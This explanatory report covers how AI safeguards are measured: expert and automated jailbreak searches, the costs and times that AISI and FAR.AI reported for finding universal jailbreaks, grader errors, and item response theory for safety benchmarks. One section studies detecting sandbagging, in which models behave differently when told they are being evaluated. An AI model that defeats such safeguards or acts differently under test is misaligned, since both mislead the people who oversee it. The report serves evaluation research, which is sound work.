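MLCommons had planned to release version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark in the first quarter of 2026. In February, MLCommons (2026) instead introduced a method for testing single-prompt jailbreaks that starts from a taxonomy, a systematic classification of attacks. This could help with unequal tactics, because testers could give each family of attacks a fixed weight and replace old attacks with new ones from the same family. In June, MLCommons still listed version 0.5 as the benchmark's draft release.

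Even with a better classification, a fixed set of attacks would not adapt to the system as a person does. For the first AILuminate release, the testing company PRISM Eval built a tool that revises its prompts based on the results. Ghosh and colleagues report a preliminary analysis in which the prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of revision. Techniques that worked on one system were often less effective on others. PRISM Eval planned to measure a system's defences by how attack success rises with each round, which would account for the attacker's effort as well as the final result.

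## Hours and dollars needed to defeat a model's safeguards

In May 2024, the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) published results from testing simple jailbreaks on four widely used chatbots. When the testers repeated the attacks five times, the models gave harmful responses in 90% to 100% of cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. Attack success rates this close to 100% barely distinguish one model from another.

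Testers can instead choose an outcome in advance and measure how many hours or dollars they need to reach it. The outcome is usually a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a range of requests it should refuse. A harmful project would involve many questions, so a method that works repeatedly matters more than a single answer.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. AISI timed how long an expert red-teamer (a tester who plays the attacker) needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on each model. It took 10 minutes on the older model and over seven hours on the newer one, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well. The tester found and applied a publicly known weakness on the older model but needed a new attack for the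 newer one.

AISI doesn't say how many testers or repeated trials there were, so each time may be a single observation. If a search were equally likely to succeed in any minute and the two models were equally hard to break, the second search would still take at least 42 times as long as the first (seven hours against ten minutes) in about 1 of 43 comparisons. If the newer model were ten times as hard to break, a ratio that large would occur in about one comparison in five. Real searches are less random than this, but the calculation suggests that the newer model is probably harder to break, though how much harder is very uncertain.

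AISI also doesn't name the models or their developers, so part of the difference may be due to differences between companies rather than change over time. It adds that a novice would probably need far longer, and that a model's compliance doesn't show whether its answers are accurate.

The times depend on what is publicly known about jailbreaks as well as on the models. The 10 minutes don't include the work of whoever first discovered the weakness. If the newer model's jailbreak became public before the developer fixed it, the next tester might need only minutes too.

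### Other requests and other developers

AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, but the time needed varies widely. Xander Davies, who leads an AISI red team, gives approximate figures in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* and calls time "a pretty rough metric".

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
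| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | About 30 |
| Recent models from two developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours | About 10 |

The choice of request and developer can therefore affect the time needed to defeat a model's safeguards almost as much as the six months did. Anyone who compared a well-defended model with a later one from a less careful company could find that this time had fallen. AISI attributes the gains to extra safeguards, such as separate models that monitor conversations, which some companies apply mainly to biological misuse. It saw much less progress on models with open weights, because attackers can alter the model.

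In spring 2026, AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against requests for help with hacking. *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (The Decoder) and *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) both report that AISI's team needed about six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. That is close to the seven hours for biological misuse, though for a different kind of request. Six hours would be a large improvement if hacking was among the requests that had taken 10 minutes in Davies's example, but he doesn't list them. OpenAI then updated its safety system several times, and AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

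By late November 2026, AISI had listed no second edition of the Trends Report on its blog, and no new series of jailbreak times.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. The leaderboard measures effort in dollars and relies mainly on an automated search instead of a person's working time. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly from public sources, and had a program combine them at random into 1,000 different attacks. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

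The harmful requests cover five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber, with 72 requests in each. To save money, the researchers first tried every attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half of them went on to 24 more, and those that again worked on at least half went on to all 72. An attack counts as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one domain.

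| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

All four models faced the same attacks and requests, though some settings differed. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did less reasoning in the first round than the other two. Timm and colleagues say that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the difference in reasoning can't explain why Fable 5 and Sol held up better.

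Both searches found more jailbreaks for Grok than for Gemini, but random search found 3.5 times as many and the expert's attacks only 1.7 times as many. On Grok, 77% of the attacks the expert chose worked, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, so a skilled attacker would probably spend much less on queries than the table suggests.

### The average jailbreak and the first one

The average cost is the total spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Multiplying the average by that number gives a total of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. Gemini's average is almost five times Grok's, mainly because the search found fewer jailbreaks and partly because it cost more.

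An attacker needs only one jailbreak. Suppose a search of 1,000 attacks costs $4,000 and finds 20 jailbreaks, an average of $200 each. An attacker who tries the same attacks in random order and stops at the first success can expect to pay about $190, which is close to the average. The average and the attacker's actual cost differ more because the attacker must also confirm that the jailbreak is reliable, and because many of the successes may be variants of one idea.

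Timm and colleagues estimate the cost of the first jailbreak with a formula that takes both into account:

estimated cost = price per query × queries per attack × attacks tried per success × redundancy factor

The cost estimate is based on the assumption that the attacker screens each attack on eight requests and tests only the survivors further, up to 103 queries per attack. That is enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with conventional error rates. If 10% of attacks survive the screen, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries per attack. The cost is then multiplied by a redundancy factor, which is 1 if the successful attacks share no distinguishing components and rises as they become more alike. At 5 cents per query, with one success per 50 attacks and a redundancy factor of 2, the estimate is 0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 2, or about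 $88.

The redundancy factor is questionable. If an attacker tries a fixed list of attacks in random order, the expected wait for the first success depends on how many of the attacks work, not on how similar they are. Similarity matters more for an attacker with a different list, because if the successful attacks all share one idea, that list might not include it.

These are the estimates for the two models that failed:

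| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | None found | None found |

Without the screening step, the cost of breaking Grok rose to between $719 and $954, and the cost of breaking Gemini rose to between $1,900 and $6,200. Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

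The ranking of domains is less stable and depends on which cost is measured. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak. But by the estimated cost of the first jailbreak, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. This could happen if the search found many cyber jailbreaks but most were near-duplicates or barely passed the 75% threshold.

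The announcement also states that a $58 attack extracted harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". The technical results don't support this as a claim about universal jailbreaks. The $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and the random search found no universal jailbreak for biology.

### A lower bound when the search finds nothing

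FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists, would cost more than about $14,000 to find. The researchers calculated this lower bound from the size of the unsuccessful search. If 0.3% of possible attacks of this kind worked, the chance that 1,000 random ones would all fail would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. The researchers therefore take 0.3%, or about one success in 330 attacks, as the highest plausible success rate. They estimate that a search at that rate would cost $14,200.

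The bound applies to the average search, and a lucky attacker could succeed sooner. Even if only 0.3% of attacks succeed, an attacker has a 26% chance of finding a jailbreak within the first 100.

The bound also depends on how many attacks the researchers tried. If they had tried 10,000 without success, it would have been about ten times as high, although the models would have been no safer. The bound is the same $14,200 for all five domains on both models, and for biology on Grok and Gemini, so it can't be used to rank these safeguards. It also can't be used to measure progress between versions, because the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks in this test either.

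The bound covers only attacks that the researchers write in advance, not methods that adapt to a model's responses. Adaptive methods cost more to run but can work better on well-defended models. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 also shows that a fixed list can miss attacks that work, although OpenAI had updated that model's safeguards before FAR.AI tested it.

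### How the judge affects the count

Three automated graders had to agree before a response counted as a success. To check them, FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 responses by hand. The graders flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

False alarms can't easily create a universal jailbreak, because an attack that never works would still score only about 2%. Missed successes are a bigger problem. If the graders' errors were the same for every attack, the formula of Chouldechova and colleagues would give a jailbreak that works on a share α of requests an expected score of:

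0.764 × α + 0.023 × (1 − α)

A jailbreak must work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. One that works on 90% would score about 69% and probably not count as universal. The true number of universal jailbreaks, by FAR.AI's own definition, could therefore be much higher than the number reported.

In biology, the graders missed a third of the real successes and made no false alarms in the sample. At that rate, even a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 67%, below the threshold. The errors are probably not spread that evenly, since the expert's attacks on an older model, Grok 4.3, included ten universal jailbreaks for biology. The sample also had only 60 real successes in biology. Still, the absence of biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

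The main comparison covered Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the hand-labelled sample. The responses from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 included no real successes, so nobody knows how often the graders would miss one from those companies' models. The graders also don't check whether harmful instructions are correct.

### An hour of effort changes from year to year

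Break times from different years are also hard to compare because attackers improve. Davies says that each time defenders have made progress, his team has developed more sophisticated attacks. If two models tested in different years each take seven hours to break, the later one probably has stronger safeguards, because its testers know more and have better tools.

The cost of an attack can fall quickly even when the target stays the same. To test hacking ability, AISI built a simulated company network and had AI models try to take control of it, with the models' own safeguards switched off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, also always succeeded, but took 15.4 hours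 and $168, making it about 60% cheaper on the same network. Breaking into a network is a different task from jailbreaking a chatbot, so that percentage may not apply to safeguards, but testers who use AI could see similar savings.

Counts of human hours also leave out automated work. AISI's red team uses a program that sends a chatbot thousands of prompts, according to The Star. OpenAI says in *GPT-5.6*, its safety report on the model family, that it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. A single chip would need about 80 years. There is no obvious way to convert chip hours into hours of expert human work.

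Dollar costs can be used to compare attacks by people with attacks by machines, but prices change. FAR.AI's figures include the developer's price per query, so a company that halved its prices would make its model look half as secure. Dividing the cost by the price per query would remove this effect.

Safeguards can also be measured by the number of attempts needed to break them, which doesn't depend on prices. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that an attempt to get help with chemical weapons will break a model's safeguards. In November 2026, this chance was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have a 50% chance of success after about 12 attempts on Gemini and 49 on GPT. But attempts from different years may not be comparable, because newer attacks can be more effective than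 older ones.

### Holding the attacker fixed

The table uses made-up numbers to show how to separate a change in the model from a change in the attackers. It gives the hours that attackers from each of two years would need to break models from each of those years.

| | Attackers of 2025 | Attackers of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model of 2025 | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Model of 2026 | 24 hours | 6 hours |

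The newer model takes three times as long to break as the older one against either group of attackers. But attackers became four times as fast between 2025 and 2026, so the measured time fell from 8 hours for the older model to 6 hours for the newer one. Testers would normally publish only those two times, which make the newer model look easier to break.

Human testers can't easily fill in the other two cells, because they can't forget what they have learned since 2025, and anyone who has already broken the older model will be quicker the next time. An automated attacker can stay the same. FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 attacks on Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, so changes in attackers' skill can't explain the differences between the two models' results. The newer model no longer had any universal jailbreaks for biology, but it had about as many as before, or more, in each of the other four domains.

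OpenAI made a similar comparison with its own set of cyber jailbreak tests. *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. The share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, or by almost four fifths.

Like any fixed list of attacks, a fixed attacker gives only a lower bound on how often a model can be made to fail, and developers can train against it. Once it no longer breaks any of the strongest models, it also can't measure further improvement in them. This has already happened with Claude and GPT on FAR.AI's test.

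*Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes how OpenAI tested the model with jailbreaks from earlier rounds, to check that old weaknesses stay fixed, and with new rounds using its latest automated attackers. To find out how much the attackers have improved, testers would also have to run the latest attackers on an older model with its original safeguards, if OpenAI still offers it.

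## Item response theory applied to safety benchmarks

The last of the five adjustments is to estimate each item's difficulty from a table of passes and fails, usually with item response theory (IRT). IRT comes from psychometrics, the measurement of people's abilities and traits with tests. Several groups applied IRT to safety benchmarks in 2026.

### The two-parameter model

Most of these studies use the same formula for the probability P that a model passes an item:

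P = σ(a(θ − b))

- θ (theta) is the model's ability, which on a safety test means its tendency to respond as the test rewards. A test of harmful requests rewards refusing, and a test of over-refusal rewards answering.
- b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model passes half the time.
- a is the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point.
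- σ is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. It reverses the logit.

The table applies the formula to two items with a discrimination of 1.5.

| | Model of ability 0 | Model of ability 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item of difficulty −2 | 95.3% | 99.8% | 4.5 points |
| Item of difficulty 1 | 18% | 82% | 64 points |

The two models would look almost equally safe on a test made only of items like the first, but one would look far safer on a test made only of items like the second. The models' abilities are the same on both tests, and the gap between the models on the logit scale is 1.5 × 2 = 3 for both items.

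A program estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit the table of results. The table alone doesn't fix the scale, since adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty wouldn't change the predictions. Researchers therefore add an assumption, usually that abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 2 has a definite meaning only within the study that estimated it, and putting results from separate years on one scale takes a further step.

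IRT changes little when every model has answered the same items. The estimated ability then depends only on the total discrimination of the items a model passed, so a hard item counts no more than an easy one with the same discrimination. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted the formula to six benchmarks and found that ability and raw score ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.97. Difficulty matters when models have answered different items, as happens when a test changes.

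### How precisely a test measures ability

The same formula shows how much each item contributes to the estimate. The information from an item is:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

An item provides the most information about a model's ability when the model has an even chance of passing it. The standard error of an ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all the items. For the model of ability 2 in the table above, the harder item provides about 60 times as much information as the easier one, because the model passes the easier item 99.8% of the time and its result is almost certain in advance.

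Spagliardi and colleagues conclude that IRT can still distinguish models whose raw scores are bunched near the maximum, and this formula can be used to test that claim. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 prompts, 67 of the 77 models they analysed had safety scores above 0.95, and their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06.

Suppose a model's ability is five units above the difficulty of every item, and each item has a discrimination of 1. The model passes each item 99.3% of the time, and each item provides only 0.0066 units of information. The standard error of the ability estimate is about 1.2 after 100 such items and about 0.4 after 1,000. If two models each have a standard error of 0.4, their estimates must differ by about 1.1 units before we can be confident that one is safer. The models' abilities span nearly five units, so those at the two ends probably do differ, but many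 neighbours in the ranking may not.

Ability estimates also become less precise near the top of the scale. When a model passes almost everything and the discriminations are 1, the total information is roughly the number of items it fails. On 1,000 items, a model that scores 0.957 has failed 43, which gives a standard error of about 0.15, while a model that scores 0.999 has failed one and has a standard error of about 1. If the items were equally difficult, a second failure would lower the stronger model's estimated ability by about 0.7, so a single mistake by the judge could change its rank by several places.

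Greater discrimination wouldn't help if all the items were this easy, so the test needs harder ones. With a discrimination of 2, the model five units above the easy items would fail so rarely that 1,000 of them would leave a standard error of 2.3.

A model with 43 failures and a model with one already had different raw scores. Much of the apparent gain in resolution comes from converting the scores to a scale, such as the logit scale, that stretches differences near 100%.

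The starting assumption about abilities also affects the reported precision. Spagliardi and colleagues assume that abilities follow a bell curve centred on 0, which adds one unit to the total information. In the example with 100 items, this lowers the standard error from 1.2 to 0.8 without any new data. The assumption also fits these models poorly, since it predicts that about 12% of them would have abilities above 1.19, when at least 87% did.

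### Shorter tests

Once researchers know which items are informative, they can give each model a different, shorter test. In adaptive testing, a program estimates a model's ability after each response and then picks the item that would be most informative at that level. The models' scores can still be placed on the same scale, even though the models answered different questions.

Spagliardi and colleagues ranked models on AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark of 5,694 items, using six adaptively chosen items per model. The correlation with the full benchmark's ranking was 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random items. With about 50 items, random selection did nearly as well. Random items were as good as adaptively chosen ones on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and better on SafetyBench, a large multiple-choice test, once the samples were big enough to reproduce the ranking well.

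Short tests could make it affordable to rerun older models whenever a benchmark changes. But a high rank correlation shows only that the short test ranks models in nearly the same order as the full one. It doesn't show that the full test measures safety, or that the same items will suit the next generation of models.

### Estimating difficulty from a few hundred models

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies. It covers 192 language models and eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. The researchers removed unanswered items and those on which every model scored the same, which left 5,067.

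That is a large sample of models but a small one compared with human testing, where thousands of people may take a test. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the precision of an item's estimated difficulty and discrimination depends mainly on the number of test-takers, so adding items doesn't make up for having too few models.

A small sample of models can make an item seem to discriminate better than it does. If every model above some ability passes an item and every model below it fails, the estimated discrimination grows without limit, even if the split was partly luck. To test for this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues divided the models into two halves and fitted each separately. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked their estimates in the other. On HarmBench, these items kept only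 38% of their estimated discrimination. Adding assumptions that discouraged extreme values raised this to 76%.

Estimates also depend on which models are in the sample. Spagliardi and colleagues warn against treating difficulty as a fixed property of an item. In a post about their own study, also titled *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that future models will need a new calibration. One reason is that items leak, and if a model has trained on a leaked item, scoring it with the item's old difficulty makes the model look safer than it is.

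### Three factors in eight benchmarks

The formula assumes that one ability determines the responses to all the items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first fitted it to each benchmark separately, which gave every model eight abilities. They then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that would explain the correlations between many measurements. This part of the study used the 134 models with a valid grade for every item.

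One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors after the tests that seemed to define them.

| Factor | Benchmarks | How they grade responses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, with OR-Bench-Hard pointing the opposite way | Language models |
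| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity program and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | Matching against fixed phrases |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both test whether models refuse harmful requests, and models' abilities on the two correlated at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful. Its correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench were between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness (0.01) but correlated with contextual harm (0.65).

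The number of factors is uncertain. Two standard criteria supported three factors, but a variant of one supported two, and another measure of fit stayed poor regardless of the number. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat as firm only the finding that there are at least two factors.

The factors' names are uncertain too. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both consist of harmful requests, yet neither belongs to the refusal factor. The three groups match three ways of grading, shown in the last column of the table, so some of the shared variation could come from the grading rather than the models' behaviour. Grading all the responses with the same judge would test this. Differences in grading can't easily explain the negative correlations, however, because language models graded both OR-Bench-Hard and the tests at the other end of its factor.

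### Why a single safety trend is ill-defined

Suppose a developer makes its next model stricter. Ability rises by 1 on every test of harmful requests and falls by 1 on every test of over-refusal. The average change then depends on which tests are in the suite:

| Tests of harmful requests | Tests of over-refusal | Average change in ability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | +0.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | −0.6 |

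The same change in behaviour appears as progress, no change or decline depending on how the suite weights harmful answers against unnecessary refusals. Knowing the difficulty of every item wouldn't determine that weighting, because someone has to decide how many unnecessary refusals are as bad as one harmful answer. Adding another test of harmful requests to the suite changes the weighting, even if nobody intended it to.

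Reversing the over-refusal scores makes the average more consistent, but not more useful as a measure of safety. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, which measures over-refusal, and tried to reproduce the resulting ranking from 25 items. The correlation was 0.79 when they used the original scores and 0.96 when they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores. After the reversal, refusing raises a model's score on all three tests, so a model that refused every request would rank first.

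The negative correlation describes how this group of models differed, and doesn't mean that a developer must accept more of one failure to reduce the other. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found the two kinds of refusal almost unrelated, and a newer model can improve on both. Separate trends for harmful requests and over-refusal would show such an improvement, whereas an average could rise for a model that had only become stricter.

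### Several dimensions in one benchmark

Restricting the trend to harmful requests may not be enough. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, asked whether the tendency to refuse such requests is a single quantity. They used results from HELM Safety, a collection of safety tests run by Stanford University. Three of its four relevant datasets were saturated, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67% across 81 models.

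The researchers hid a fifth of the HarmBench responses and tried to predict them from the rest. They measured error by log-loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily. The best item response model with a single ability had a log-loss of 0.322. A model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer text, and requests to reproduce copyrighted material had a lower log-loss of 0.258.

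The copyright items stood out most. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised that text, which has little to do with its willingness to refuse. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, two abilities still predicted the responses better than one in all five repetitions, but the difference was small (0.278 against 0.293).

Combining these abilities into one score can distort comparisons between companies. Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models by their overall HarmBench ability and found 13 items on which the two groups still differed more than chance would explain. When they matched the models separately for each of the three kinds of request, only one such item remained. Two models can have the same overall score when one does better on copyright and the other on direct requests. But matching within each kind can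 hide real differences between developers, so the study doesn't rule them out.

With a single ability, the two-parameter model had a log-loss of 0.470, worse than the 0.330 of a simpler version that gives all items the same discrimination. Because the simpler version is a special case of the two-parameter model, this suggests that 81 models were too few to estimate every item's discrimination well by this method. Three abilities also beat one when all items had equal discrimination, so the case for several dimensions doesn't depend on the two-parameter model.

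### Models that behave differently under test

Because the formula gives a probability for every response, it can also reveal unlikely patterns of responses. A model that fails many easy items but passes much harder ones is unusual even if its total score is ordinary. In human exams, such patterns can be a sign of cheating or carelessness.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this idea to look for sandbagging, in which a model misrepresents its normal behaviour during a test. They created examples with a system prompt that told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They then set a threshold that would flag 10% of the ordinary models.

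| Where the extra caution applied | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Only the model's weakest category of harm | 28 of 31 |
| Only items with a trigger phrase | 29 of 30 |
| Every item | 11 of 31 |

A model that is more cautious on every item produces nearly the same pattern as one that is simply stricter. Comparing the model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of the runs in which it was more cautious on every item. This check requires an earlier test on which the model behaved normally, and a real change in training could also trigger it.

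Because of false alarms, a flag doesn't prove that a model is selectively cautious. If five models in a group of 100 were selectively cautious, the first check would probably catch all or nearly all of them, but it would also flag nine or ten of the others. The test cases were also easy, because the models were following an instruction. The experiments don't show that the checks would catch a model trained to avoid them.

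Saved responses can also reveal that the model behind a hosted service has changed. One service's TruthfulQA grades changed on 33.6% of items over two months, although the researchers expected ordinary variation to change only about 2%. A trend plotted under that model's name could have combined results from two different systems.

### Separating models, prompts and languages

A test can also become harder or easier when someone translates it. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, extended the two-parameter model to separate the effects of the model, the prompt and the language. They used MultiJail, which has 315 prompts in each of ten languages, and collected ten responses to each prompt from 61 model configurations. The probability of a safe response is:

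P = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here α is the prompt's discrimination. The other terms divide ability and difficulty into parts:

| Symbol | What it measures |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's general robustness |
| δ | How much more or less robust the model is in this language |
| β | The prompt's difficulty in English |
| γ | The general effect of the language on difficulty |
| τ | Any extra difficulty of this prompt in this language |

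The last term, τ, can expose faulty items. The Bengali translation turned a request about hot-wiring a car into a question about warming one up. Only 43% of the responses counted as safe, and the estimated τ was 8.2, one of the highest in the study. Judged by raw scores, these responses would have suggested weak safeguards in Bengali. Overall, however, poor translation accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ.

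Earlier research had found that models were less safe in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Javanese. Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, including all 16 based on Grok. The Grok configurations gave unsafe responses 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% of the time in Bengali. They failed to understand the prompt in only about 2% of the responses that the researchers checked, so poor comprehension doesn't explain the difference.

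The 61 configurations come from 16 models run at different settings, and configurations of the same model had nearly identical abilities, so they are not independent. When the researchers kept one configuration per model, six of the 16 were least safe in English, about the same proportion as among all 61.

θ is the model's robustness in English, because the calculation sets δ, γ and τ to zero for English, although Zhang and colleagues call θ independent of language. When they used each of the other nine languages as the reference instead, the rankings by θ had an average correlation of 0.88 with each other. The ranking is therefore fairly stable, but it depends partly on the choice of reference language.

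The study also concludes that safety is mainly one-dimensional, because the leading factor on MultiJail was 7.4 times as strong as the next. This does not necessarily contradict the three factors of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, since MultiJail consists of harmful requests and has no separate tests of truthfulness or over-refusal. One factor can also dominate while others still improve predictions, as they did on HarmBench. On XSafety, a second multilingual benchmark, the leading factor was only 3.3 times as strong as the next, just above the researchers' minimum of 3.

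Even on MultiJail, θ may partly reflect over-refusal. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as harmless or open to a harmless reading, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using one's credit card. Refusing such a prompt still counts as a safe response.

The estimates were less useful for unfamiliar models than for unfamiliar languages. The researchers scored predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen safe response would be rated more likely to be safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. The score was 0.875 for a language left out of the fit, while simpler methods that relied on each language's past results did no better than guessing. For a family of models left out of the fit, the score was 0.834, lower than the 0.863 from looking up the average result for each prompt in each language.

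Separating γ from τ requires a further assumption, because raising γ by 1 for Swahili and lowering τ by 1 for every Swahili prompt would leave all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 anchor prompts whose difficulty seemed to change least between languages, and assumed that τ was close to zero for them.

They tested this choice on simulated data where they knew which prompts had changed. When a quarter of the prompts had changed by realistic amounts in both directions, about 9% of the chosen anchors were faulty. When half had become harder by the same amount, 60% of the anchors were faulty, which is worse than choosing at random. The shared change looked like an effect of the language, so the method picked the prompts that had moved together. Anchor items in tests from different years could fail in the same way if many of them had leaked.

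## Linking tests from different years

Suppose a developer calibrates a safety test with item response theory in 2024, then calibrates a revised version in 2026. Each fit usually sets the average ability of the models it includes to 0, so the two sets of abilities are on different scales. Even if the models tested in 2026 were all much safer than those tested in 2024, their average ability would still be 0.

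### Anchor items

Anchor items, which appear unchanged in both versions, can connect the two scales. Suppose their mean difficulty is 0.2 in the 2024 fit and −0.9 in the 2026 fit. The items are the same, so the scale must have shifted, and adding 1.1 to every value from the 2026 fit converts it to the 2024 scale. The average 2026 model moves from 0 to 1.1, and a model with an ability of 0.5 moves to 1.6. The difficulties of the new items are converted the same way.

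Newer models pass the anchors more often, which is the evidence for the shift. The average 2024 model passes an item with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0.2 about 45% of the time. The average 2026 model passes the same item, which now has a difficulty of −0.9, about 71% of the time.

Adding 1.1 is enough only if the spread of the models' abilities hasn't changed, because each fit also sets their standard deviation to 1. If the models of 2026 differ more widely than those of 2024, one unit in the 2026 fit covers a larger difference, and the anchors' difficulties look closer together. The conversion then needs two constants:

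2024 value = A × 2026 value + B

A is the standard deviation of the anchors' difficulties in the 2024 fit divided by their standard deviation in the 2026 fit. B is the anchors' mean difficulty in 2024 minus A times their mean in 2026. If the standard deviations are 1.0 and 0.8 and the means are 0.2 and −0.9, A is 1.25 and B is 0.2 + 1.25 × 0.9, or about 1.3. The average model of 2026 has then gained 1.3 units, instead of the 1.1 it would have gained if A were 1.

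More anchors make the link more precise. If the shifts of individual anchors have a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the link has a standard error of 0.25 with four anchors and 0.1 with 25.

*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes a more elaborate version for tests that change continuously. The method chooses the constants that bring the anchors' predicted score curves from the two periods as close together as possible, giving more weight to anchors with more responses. Repeating the calculation for many plausible sets of item estimates carries the link's uncertainty into the final results. The anchors need to keep their difficulty only as a group, because the changes can cancel out if some have become easier and others harder.

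### When the anchors leak

Leaks all make items look easier, so their effects don't cancel out. Suppose the average model has really gained 0.6 units, and half of the anchor items have leaked into training data, which makes those items look another unit easier.

| Anchors | Mean difficulty, 2024 fit | Mean difficulty, 2026 fit | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half that stayed secret | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
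| Half that leaked | 0.2 | −1.4 | 1.6 |
| All | 0.2 | −0.9 | 1.1 |

The overall means are the same as in the first example, so the calculation again gives a gain of 1.1, almost double the real one. It also places the new items half a unit too high on the 2024 scale. The developer would overestimate both how much its models had improved and how hard its new test was.

In this case, a plot of each anchor's shift would show two groups. If all the anchors had leaked, their shifts would match, and the plot would show an apparent gain of 1.6 with no sign of a problem. A developer can guard against this by running a few models from 2024 on the new items. These models' abilities on the 2024 scale are already known, and they finished training before the leak, so their results provide a second estimate of the link that doesn't rely on the anchors.

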